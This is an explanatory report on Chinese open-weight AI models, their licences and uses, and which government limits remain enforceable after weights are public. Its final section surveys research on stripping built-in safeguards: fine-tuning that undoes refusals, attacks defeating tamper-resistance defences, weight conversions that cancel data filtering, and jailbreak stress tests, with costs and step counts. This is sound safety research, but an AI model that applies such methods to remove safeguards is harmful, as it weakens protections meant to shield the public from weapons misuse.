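# Chinese open-weight AI models and the limits on later restraint

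## What open-weight release means and how Chinese labs came to depend on it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published the trained model for anyone to download and run on their own computers. Many of the strongest come from China. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, publishes the Qwen models. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou startup that grew out of a hedge fund, publishes models under its own name. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI publishes Kimi, and Z.ai, a Tsinghua University spin-off, publishes GLM. Their best-known American competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, keep their leading models on servers they control. This matters to any government that may later want to cap what AI systems can do, because a rule that covers a company's servers does not automatically cover copies on other people's computers.

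### Weights, hosted models and source code

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. What it has learned sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that afterwards determine which output follows from which input. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), but uses only about 104 billion at a time. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts: they divide parts of the network into many blocks, and a small router picks a few blocks for each token. In Alibaba's Qwen3.8, each such layer holds 512 experts, and a token passes through ten chosen ones plus one that is always on, as the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) explains. The design saves arithmetic, not storage, since the machine must still hold the whole file. Running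 the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, notes the Stanford researcher Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

Users of a hosted model don't receive its weights. They send text to the provider's computers through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) and get an answer back. The provider can filter or log their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model. It has none of these controls over someone who runs downloaded weights.

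The same model often exists in both forms. Alibaba sells Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted service built on the weights it has published, with extra features for commercial use. DeepSeek also uses both channels. In a policy summary of 3 December 2026, it said that releasing weights reduces its control over their use, and that the protections on its servers do not carry over to downloaded copies (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Yicai).

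Open weights are also less than full open source. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of the Chinese labs, describes a gradient from models only the developer can use to models anyone can download. Many people reserve "open source" for releases that include the training data and training code, which few developers publish. The study lists open weights, architecture and code, along with technical reports, for the four Chinese model families it compares. Without the training data, outsiders cannot retrace how a model was made, but they can still run and change it.

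Chinese usage blurs the distinction between open source and open weights. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI, "open source" mostly means open weights. Webster adds that officials have used the phrase more broadly since a national AI plan of 2017, so an official who praises open source has not necessarily endorsed the release of any particular model's weights. Companies also open things other than models. In December 2026, DeepSeek released the code for DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

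### What the licences allow

A model's licence sets out what people who download it may legally do with it. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek chose for R1 and Z.ai chose for GLM-4.5, lets people use, modify and redistribute a model, including commercially. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba chose for Qwen3, allows the same and adds a patent grant, which protects users from lawsuits over patented technology in the model. Neither licence lists forbidden uses.

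Moonshot released Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to credit the model.

Licence terms were stricter at first. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in 2024 Alibaba allowed only research use of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 variants they examined, and that in December of that year DeepSeek restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use of V3. Within months, both companies had put permissive licences on more capable models. DeepSeek still releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

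### What people do with a downloaded model

Most users change a model in some way. The most common change is fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller set of examples, which usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training. People's Daily reports that the display maker BOE combined Chinese open models with its own production-line data to build a system that detects screen defects. Singapore's national AI programme built a model for South-East Asian languages on Qwen. A model made by fine-tuning a published one, compressing it or merging it with another model is called a derivative. Its maker can publish it too, for others to build on.

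Compression stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which reduces their precision but makes the model cheaper to run and lets more people run it. For example, 2.8 trillion weights would fill about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but only 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Developers now often compress their own models. Alibaba planned to publish an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the same day as the model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026). TestingCatalog's *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that Moonshot trained the model to tolerate 4-bit weights, aiming for nearly double the speed with no loss of accuracy.

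Distillation, by contrast, needs only a model's outputs. A developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" to imitate them. DeepSeek used R1 to teach a set of students with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it took from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and from Llama 3, a model by the American company Meta. The students imitated R1's step-by-step reasoning but were small enough to run on far cheaper machines, at a much lower running cost. A competitor can use the same method to copy some of a hosted model's abilities without obtaining its weights.

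### From Llama to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese companies hurried to produce their own models, and many started from the open weights of Meta's Llama or copied its architecture, Meinhardt and colleagues write. Alibaba introduced its first Tongyi Qianwen model, the forerunner of today's Qwen line, in April 2023. DeepSeek-V2 and Z.ai's GLM-4 followed in May and June 2024.

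The turning point came on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It had 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token. Investors saw its efficiency as a threat to demand for AI chips, and the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. R1 appealed to developers for more practical reasons. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, it was free to adapt, cheap to run and good enough for much work, though not the best model for every purpose.

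Alibaba had been developing Qwen for years before R1, so R1 did not start the Chinese turn to openness, but it made it harder for developers to keep their models closed. Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of proprietary models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. In August, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, nearly six years earlier. By then four Chinese model families stood out, which Meinhardt and colleagues describe as follows.

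| Family | Developer | First release | Largest language model (active per token) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 671 billion (37 billion) | MIT |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 29 April 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | Apache 2.0 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 11 July 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Modified MIT |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 28 July 2025 | 355 billion (32 billion) | MIT |

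By one count, more than a dozen Chinese organisations release powerful models openly, including MiniMax, a startup that has since moved further into video. Liu (2026) reported in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* that MiniMax's H3 model of July 2026 generates clips with sound.

The models of 2026 are much larger. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). On 12 August Alibaba released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8, its first open model from its top "Max" class. Moonshot's current flagship is K3.1 Pro. Its weights appeared in early November, and the company describes it on its Kimi blog as its most capable open-weight model of this size. By 4 December Alibaba's Qwen page on Hugging Face, the main public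 site for sharing models, had a collection for the next generation, Qwen4, including an 8-bit version of a fairly small 35-billion-parameter model. Webster names DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2 as recent open releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai.

These companies tend to offer a new model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July, about two weeks before the weights came out, and Alibaba opened API access to Qwen3.8 on 3 August, nine days before publishing the weights. During that gap, the developer or the state can still decide against releasing them.

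### Why the labs publish

The labs mostly say they release open weights for the public good. Moonshot wants to speed the spread of advanced AI and promote research towards artificial general intelligence, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. DeepSeek argues in its December policy that open weights help academic research and economic innovation, make models more transparent and strengthen society's defences.

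Outside analysts put more weight on what the companies gain. Publishing a model earns a lab credibility among researchers abroad, who can test its work directly. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, has said that developers worldwide now use Chinese open models as benchmarks and foreign institutions use them as research samples. Webster argues that the reception of DeepSeek showed other Chinese startups how much an open release could help them attract investors and talent. DeepSeek itself was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, with backing from the internet company Tencent, according to Peng's (2026) news digest, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*. Investors may have been paying for the quality of DeepSeek's models, which would have drawn notice behind an API too, though probably less of it.

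A shortage of chips is another motive for releasing weights. A lab with few advanced processors has to divide them between serving users and training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users on their own machines. Huawei, for instance, announced support for K3.1 Pro on two of its chip systems. This motive could weaken as Chinese hardware improves. DeepSeek says its own service already handles substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950.

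It is less clear how openness will make money in the long run. Alibaba has the most obvious route, because it is China's leading cloud provider and customers who build on Qwen may well rent its servers to run it. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no large cloud business when Meinhardt and colleagues at Stanford studied them in late 2025, and worked with customers who ran the models elsewhere. At least 72 Chinese local government agencies had reportedly installed versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025. The Stanford team doubted that anyone yet knew how profitable such strategies would be.

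Cheap open models also undercut American companies, which charge high prices for closed ones. Webster thinks this may appeal to leaders in Beijing who want to answer US chip controls. Estimates of the discount vary. At the launch of Qwen3.8, the Zhejiang Daily reporter 祝 (2026) wrote in *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* that Alibaba's international API price was 40% of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for input and 24% for output. Xinhua put Kimi K3 at a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, while The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* described K3 as only slightly cheaper than its Western rivals. Part of the disagreement may come from the unit, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it needs many tokens to finish a task.

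The state has encouraged the labs' open-weight strategy, and Xi Jinping publicly endorsed it in July 2026, but the state did not design it. Meinhardt and colleagues find that official support has mainly taken the form of a friendly environment, with few direct subsidies, and that DeepSeek rose with little or no state help. Competition is also a major reason the labs keep publishing their models. A company that stops while its rivals continue risks losing developers to them, and this would hurt startups most because they have fewer other products to sell than Alibaba.

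A government order to all the labs at once would change their incentives. Webster, also a co-author of the Stanford study, has no doubt that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights. He infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in those models. The remaining questions are what a government can still limit once a capable model's weights are public, and whether Beijing is willing to limit the release of more capable models.

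## Which limits a government can still enforce after weights are public

People who worry about open-weight AI often treat publication as the point at which governments lose control. The argument behind this view has three premises:

1. Anyone can copy a weights file at almost no cost, and the copy works as well as the original.
2. Copies end up on machines outside the publisher's control and outside its government's jurisdiction.
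3. The file contains no remote switch, so a model keeps running whatever its publisher does.

It follows that neither the publisher nor its government can take the model back from everyone who has it.

Even very large models can be copied and run outside their developer's control. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026), which a one-gigabit connection can download in about three and a half hours. On the day the weights were released, seven providers were already serving K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models (Willison 2026). A developer could write a shutdown switch into the software that comes with a model, but users can run the weights with other software. Developers who publish their weights, or lose them in a leak, are in effect unable to shut down the systems that others build on them, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose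 AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025).

At least one Chinese lab accepts the argument. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines written by Z.ai staff and the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI, states that a developer can open a closed model later but can never reverse an open release.

All this concerns a model that is already public. A government can also try to cap the training of stronger models, stop new releases or limit domestic use, but each of these requires controlling something other than the weights already released.

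### A ceiling on training stronger models

A published model gives its users weights, but not the chips, electricity and data they would need to train something stronger from scratch. A ceiling on training can therefore work despite past releases. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted one in detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI, and they want the United States and China to lead a ban on training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total for a run measures how much computing went into it.)

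Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this ceiling would be lower than the compute used for a model that anyone can already download. Labs would have to stop training models on V3's scale while copies of V3 kept running. Scher and colleagues accept this. They think that stopping people from using released weights is infeasible but that governments can prevent large modifications to them, and they would cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would similarly let developers keep serving their existing models during a halt.

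Inspectors have a fair chance of enforcing such a ceiling, because the largest data centres use too much power and land to hide. Enforcement is weakest against training spread over many small sites, a loophole that would exist even if no lab had ever published a model. Rahman (2026) calculated in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a developer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware in clusters too small to require registration under the draft treaty, though matching GPT-5's training run this way would cost about $2.3 billion.

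Open weights give an evader a head start, because someone else has paid for the initial training. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip) unregistered. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a cluster needs about a week for 10²² FLOP, so it could reach the cap on further training in about ten weeks. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval, and that is more than enough compute for the short fine-tuning runs that can remove built-in safeguards.

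The ceiling also has to take effect before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run. After that, Scher and colleagues write, governments must control the running of models as well as their training, which takes more invasive measures. So past releases leave this restraint largely intact only while no published model is that dangerous.

### A bar on future releases

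Before a model's weights are published, the developer normally holds the only copies, so a government has to restrain only the developer to prevent a release. Webster's judgement that Beijing could stop Chinese labs from releasing weights therefore applies no matter how many models they have already published.

Such a bar would also harm foreign users more than their stock of downloads suggests. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on building fully open search systems, explains that without the original training materials, an organisation may be unable to rebuild a downloaded model with a different mixture of data or a new architecture. An organisation that relied on new releases can therefore be left unable to progress if they stop.

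A government could also delay or narrow releases without banning them. Tse and colleagues list intermediate options such as access for vetted researchers and downloads for approved users. They cite GLM-5.3, whose developer gave security partners access first and released the weights to the public only after safety evaluations.

A Chinese ban on releasing new weights does not bind labs in other countries. An insider can still leak a model's weights, and a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers. For a government that acts late, the largest gap is that people keep improving the models they already have.

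### The capability floor

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a single number could measure what an AI system can do. Then the capability open to outsiders at date t, written F(t), satisfies

F(t) ≥ max [C(m) + U(m, t)]

where C(m) is the capability of a released model m on the day of its publication, U(m, t) is what users have learned to add to it by date t, and the maximum runs over all models released so far. Old models never leave that set. The floor therefore cannot fall, provided that copies survive and people have the hardware to run them. It is a floor because outsiders may also have leaked or hosted models that are better.

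Users can raise U by fine-tuning the model for a task, giving it tools, distilling a stronger model into it, or using more computing power when they run it, for instance by letting it try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a modest model can become a powerful agent once someone puts it in a loop with memory and outside resources. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will solve it at least once in 50 attempts about 92% of the time, if the attempts are independent. Repeated attempts help most where the user can easily check which answer is right, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

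Run-time computing is hard for regulators to limit because they have mostly written their thresholds for training. Ansari notes that neither the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP nor the 10²⁶ in a since-revoked US executive order covers it. To illustrate the loophole, Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that does more computing when it runs. A ceiling on training would work better against distillation, since it would limit how strong the teacher models can get.

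Now take some numbers, all of them invented, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Date | Event | Best released model | Users' additions | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | A lab publishes model A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| July, year 1 | The government bans the release or use of anything above 65 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| January, year 2 | The lab finishes model B, which scores 80, and keeps it closed | 60 | 12 | 72 |

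By January of year 2 the legal limit is 65, but users abroad have 72. Without the ban they would have model B and at least 80, so the ban still keeps them 8 points below model B, though someone who read only its text would expect 15. A stricter limit of 50 would still leave them with 72. To hold them at 65, the government would have had to block all releases above 53, including model A, to leave room for 12 points of additions.

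Tse and colleagues give the same advice without the arithmetic. They want developers to judge a release by the most a well-resourced user could extract from the weights, and to set the danger threshold lower than for a hosted model. The additive formula is crude. A tool that helps one model may do nothing for another, and no one knows U in advance. That uncertainty is a reason for a wide margin, since a government that underestimates U cannot correct the mistake once the weights are public.

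### Limits on use inside China

To restrict how a model is used, a government has to reach the people who run it, which it can do with hosted services. Webster describes China's rules for domestically hosted generative AI as unusually well developed, and says that anyone who wants to reach many Chinese people online must pass several layers of identity checks and surveillance. Officials could probably trace someone who spread forbidden material widely, whichever model generated it.

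A person who runs downloaded weights on a private machine and keeps the results private leaves much less evidence. Ansari examined twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI at the moment of use. Ansari rated fifteen of them as relying on basic technology that commercial providers already have, but those ratings assume a cooperative provider, and the scheme largely doesn't cover models that people host themselves. Ansari also judged none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

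How far this weakens Chinese limits depends on who can run which models at home. That depends largely on memory, because the machine must hold the whole model file. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

| Model size | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 4 | 16 GB | One consumer graphics card |
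| 1 trillion (Kimi K2) | 4 | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
| 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4-Pro) | 4 | 800 GB | Two such servers |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 4 | 1,400 GB | A server with eight of Nvidia's newer, larger GB300 chips |

The size of V4-Pro comes from Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. The formula gives a minimum, because a running model also needs memory for the text it is processing and developers often keep some weights at higher precision. K3's file is about 11% larger than the table implies. NVIDIA (2026) tested K3 on eight GB300s. Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is the kind of 4-bit version of K2 that the table assumes.

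People can run these models on less hardware than the table suggests. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of how models reason, ran a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that took up about 21 GB of memory on a graphics card with 12 GB. The software moved the part that didn't fit to the computer's ordinary processor. Long answers became very slow, but the model gave the same responses.

Machines of this kind are cheap and common. *OpenJarvis* (2026) lists a $1,999 computer with 128 GB of memory, at April 2026 prices, that runs a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag may be longer in real work.

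A register of large computing sites would therefore catch some users and miss others. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s corresponds to 1,280 GB of chip memory. Running K3 as published takes more than that, so its users would have to register, but people running K2 or V4-Pro at 4 bits would not. A K3 user could also get below the threshold by compressing the model to 3 bits per parameter, which would reduce the memory needed to about 1,050 GB but probably lower the model's quality. To catch K2 users, officials would have to register single eight-chip servers, which many ordinary businesses own, and to catch users of a 32-billion-parameter model, they would have to register gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

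Governments can still police the volume of use through large data centres. One server can run one copy of K2 for a small group, but a company serving millions of customers, or running many thousands of agents at once, needs a data centre that inspectors can find. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that weights resemble encryption more than centrifuges, because they are files that people can distribute instantly, and that governments should therefore control hardware instead. Hardware controls suit training and mass deployment, but they do little about a small group that needs only one copy of a mid-sized model.

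### Recall, and the hosted model that Washington switched off

Recall is the only restraint that a government cannot enforce at all once weights are public. Beijing could order a lab to take down its files and Chinese companies to delete their copies. It might also put pressure on big foreign hosts through the lab's licence. K3's licence requires some large companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, and Moonshot could refuse to sign. These steps would make the model harder to find and less convenient to use, but they would not stop people who already have the file and ignore the licence. Copies of models that publishers withdrew in the past have remained available. Tse and colleagues concede that they can only recommend protective measures elsewhere in society if a developer finds after release that a model is too dangerous.

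Unlike a model whose weights are public, a hosted model remains within a government's reach because its provider can be ordered to suspend access. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic believed the reason was that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it turned both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the practical effect a global kill switch.

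The government could also reverse its order in stages. On 26 June it let selected American partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it ended the controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back with additional cybersecurity safeguards. The government had stopped both models and lifted the controls within 18 days.

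Washington's legal authority was less certain than its practical power. The Commerce Department had long held that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the department's claim of control over access to a model novel. One of Anthropic's customers sued. With published weights, by contrast, a government may have every legal power over the publisher and still be unable to reach the copies. Even with a hosted model, the order did not erase the answers that users had already saved, and a developer can train a student model on those.

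### How much an old release matters

One argument for open weights is that old models become obsolete, so a release that looks alarming today will seem trivial in two years. This is often true in cybersecurity, where defenders patch the flaws that an old model can find. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can, and a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2026 could still do so in 2030. The argument is also weaker if governments cap training, because models become obsolete when labs train better ones. Under a cap, the best published model stays close to the best model anywhere, and matters more for longer.

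Another reply is that open models help defenders too. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams responding to an attack can inspect and adapt open models and run them on their own machines, which makes the teams less dependent on a few closed providers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that closing access alone pushes the security problem into places that are harder to see and govern. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favour the attacker, with biological weapons as a possible example, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. Both sides can be right about different dangers, since a hospital can use an open model to find weaknesses in its own network but has no comparable way to use one against a new virus.

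The most important reply concerns marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk an open release adds beyond that of existing alternatives. A new model adds little danger, however capable it looks by itself, if it would not raise the capability floor even after users had improved it. Anthropic argued similarly against its suspension, saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already find the flaws that had worried officials. How much risk open models add in practice remains unresolved, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

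The reasoning is sound for a single release, but it can go wrong over a series because each release raises the baseline for judging the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that officials allow any release that raises the floor by less than 3 points. Ten releases of 2 points each would all pass, and together they would raise it by 20. To avoid this, the 2025 safety report proposes first setting a tolerable level of total risk, then measuring each release against that level.

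The choice of baseline also matters, because a hosted model's provider can watch for abuse and, as the events of June 2026 showed, a government can have the model switched off. A lab may justify releasing an open model by arguing that it adds nothing a hosted model can't already do. That comparison no longer holds if the hosted model is switched off after the release, because the open model is then the best one available to everybody.

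## Experiments on whether built-in safeguards survive download

If developers could build a limit on dangerous capabilities into a model's weights, every copy would carry it, and it would matter much less who had downloaded the model or whether a government could recall it. Researchers have mainly tried to do this by training a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

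A model that refuses to answer a question about a pathogen may still know the answer, so testers try to separate refusals from failures. In its biology tests, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, counts a response as a refusal only if it explicitly expresses unwillingness, not if it is merely wrong or confused. The distinction matters for the capability floor because users may need little work to recover an ability hidden by a refusal, but they have to add missing knowledge themselves.

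### How long refusals last under fine-tuning

Developers usually teach refusals after the model has learned most of what it knows from huge amounts of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute the weakness of refusals to this order, arguing that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the underlying model has it. From 2023 onwards, several groups showed that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo trained refusals.

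Researchers responded with tamper-resistance training, which is meant to make safeguards hard to undo. One method, called TAR, trains a model against simulated attempts to remove its protections. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) left TAR out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because two earlier re-evaluations had found that it held up poorly against fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and performance on other subjects. They concluded from the wider literature that attackers could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred training steps (a step is one round of adjustments to the weights).

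Later defences have not done much better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) retested five defences, including TAR and a similar method called SEAM. It included attacks that involve no fine-tuning, which earlier tests of these defences had left out. The designers had assumed that an attacker would need fine-tuning to give the model harmful abilities.

The defences are hard to rank because researchers have tested them in different ways. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that puts 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, reports that studies differ in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success, so a defence that lasts 500 steps in one study might last only 50 in another.

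Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards without hostile intent. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned protected models on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. A factory or hospital that adapts a Chinese model to its own records may therefore unknowingly weaken the model's protections and pass on the weakened version as a derivative.

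An attacker may not need to change the weights. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tried to get DeepSeek's V4 Pro to help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, and judged its built-in safeguards brittle.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that could be used for weapons. Their strictest filter searched for terms from a list and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version sent some flagged documents to a small classifier, which could restore them. Filtering used less than 1% of total training compute.

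Researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On a harder version, in which the model cannot compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted relearning it through 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge.

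This is a good result against an attacker with a small budget. Each attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost less than $140 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip per hour. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so each attack used about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the original model. A state or a well-funded criminal group could train for far longer.

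Controls on computing would not reinforce the filtering, because each attack used only about 1/800 of the compute at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require approval. Even fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same number of tokens would take about 1/50 of that threshold, counting only the parameters active for each token.

Users can also supply the missing facts when they ask a question. O'Brien and colleagues created 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models did well because they could use facts in the abstracts that they had never learned. Circuit breaking helped counter this because it interfered with using the facts as well as remembering them. But none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

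The researchers reply that the model may add little, because a person who can find the right document can read it without a model. This is a fair point about experts. It is less reassuring about novices who can find a paper but not understand it, since they would gain most from a capable model's explanation.

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects and tried to keep related biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the compute, compared with about one 30th for whole-document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was also ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with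 a leading method of "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, but Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest of these models and 400 times as many as those in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model may learn more from the text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 learned basic French from occasional phrases in English documents. A larger model might also infer a missing fact from related science. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models big enough to show dangerous abilities, so their experiments could not directly test either possibility in such models.

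*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models in October 2026 and raised a more basic doubt. It compared mathematically equivalent versions of the same model, which give the same answers when downloaded but respond differently to fine-tuning. An attacker can convert one version into another with little computation. The table gives the results after 293 training steps, averaged over three runs, except in the speed column, which gives medians.

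| Model | Steps to reach 60% on the training questions | Final score on the training questions | Final score on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as published | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster-learning version | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower-learning version | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The conversion removed all of the filtered model's resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on the unseen ones. The slower version of the unfiltered model looked better protected than the published filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once such conversions are taken into account.

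Their evidence doesn't quite establish that. The faster version of the filtered model still trailed the unfiltered model by six points on unseen questions, though this gap is uncertain, with three runs and a standard deviation of up to five points. They also stopped at 293 steps, far short of the 10,000 in the original experiment. Some of the apparent relearning may have been better guessing, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full WMDP-Bio multiple-choice test. Still, showing that a model lacks some knowledge at release doesn't show how long it would take someone to restore it.

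Filtering training data works best when the danger lies in specialised facts. It would be harder to use against cyberattacks, because finding flaws in software takes the same skills as writing and repairing it, and those skills are much of what customers want. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it cannot change the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models that people have already downloaded.

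A regulator could not easily confirm that a lab had filtered its training data. The weights file does not list what the model was trained on, and the main Chinese labs don't publish that data. The problem extends beyond China. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it had worked.

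### Testing what remains when safeguards fail

A developer can instead assume that attackers will remove the safeguards and ask how dangerous the model would then be. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with other open and closed models.

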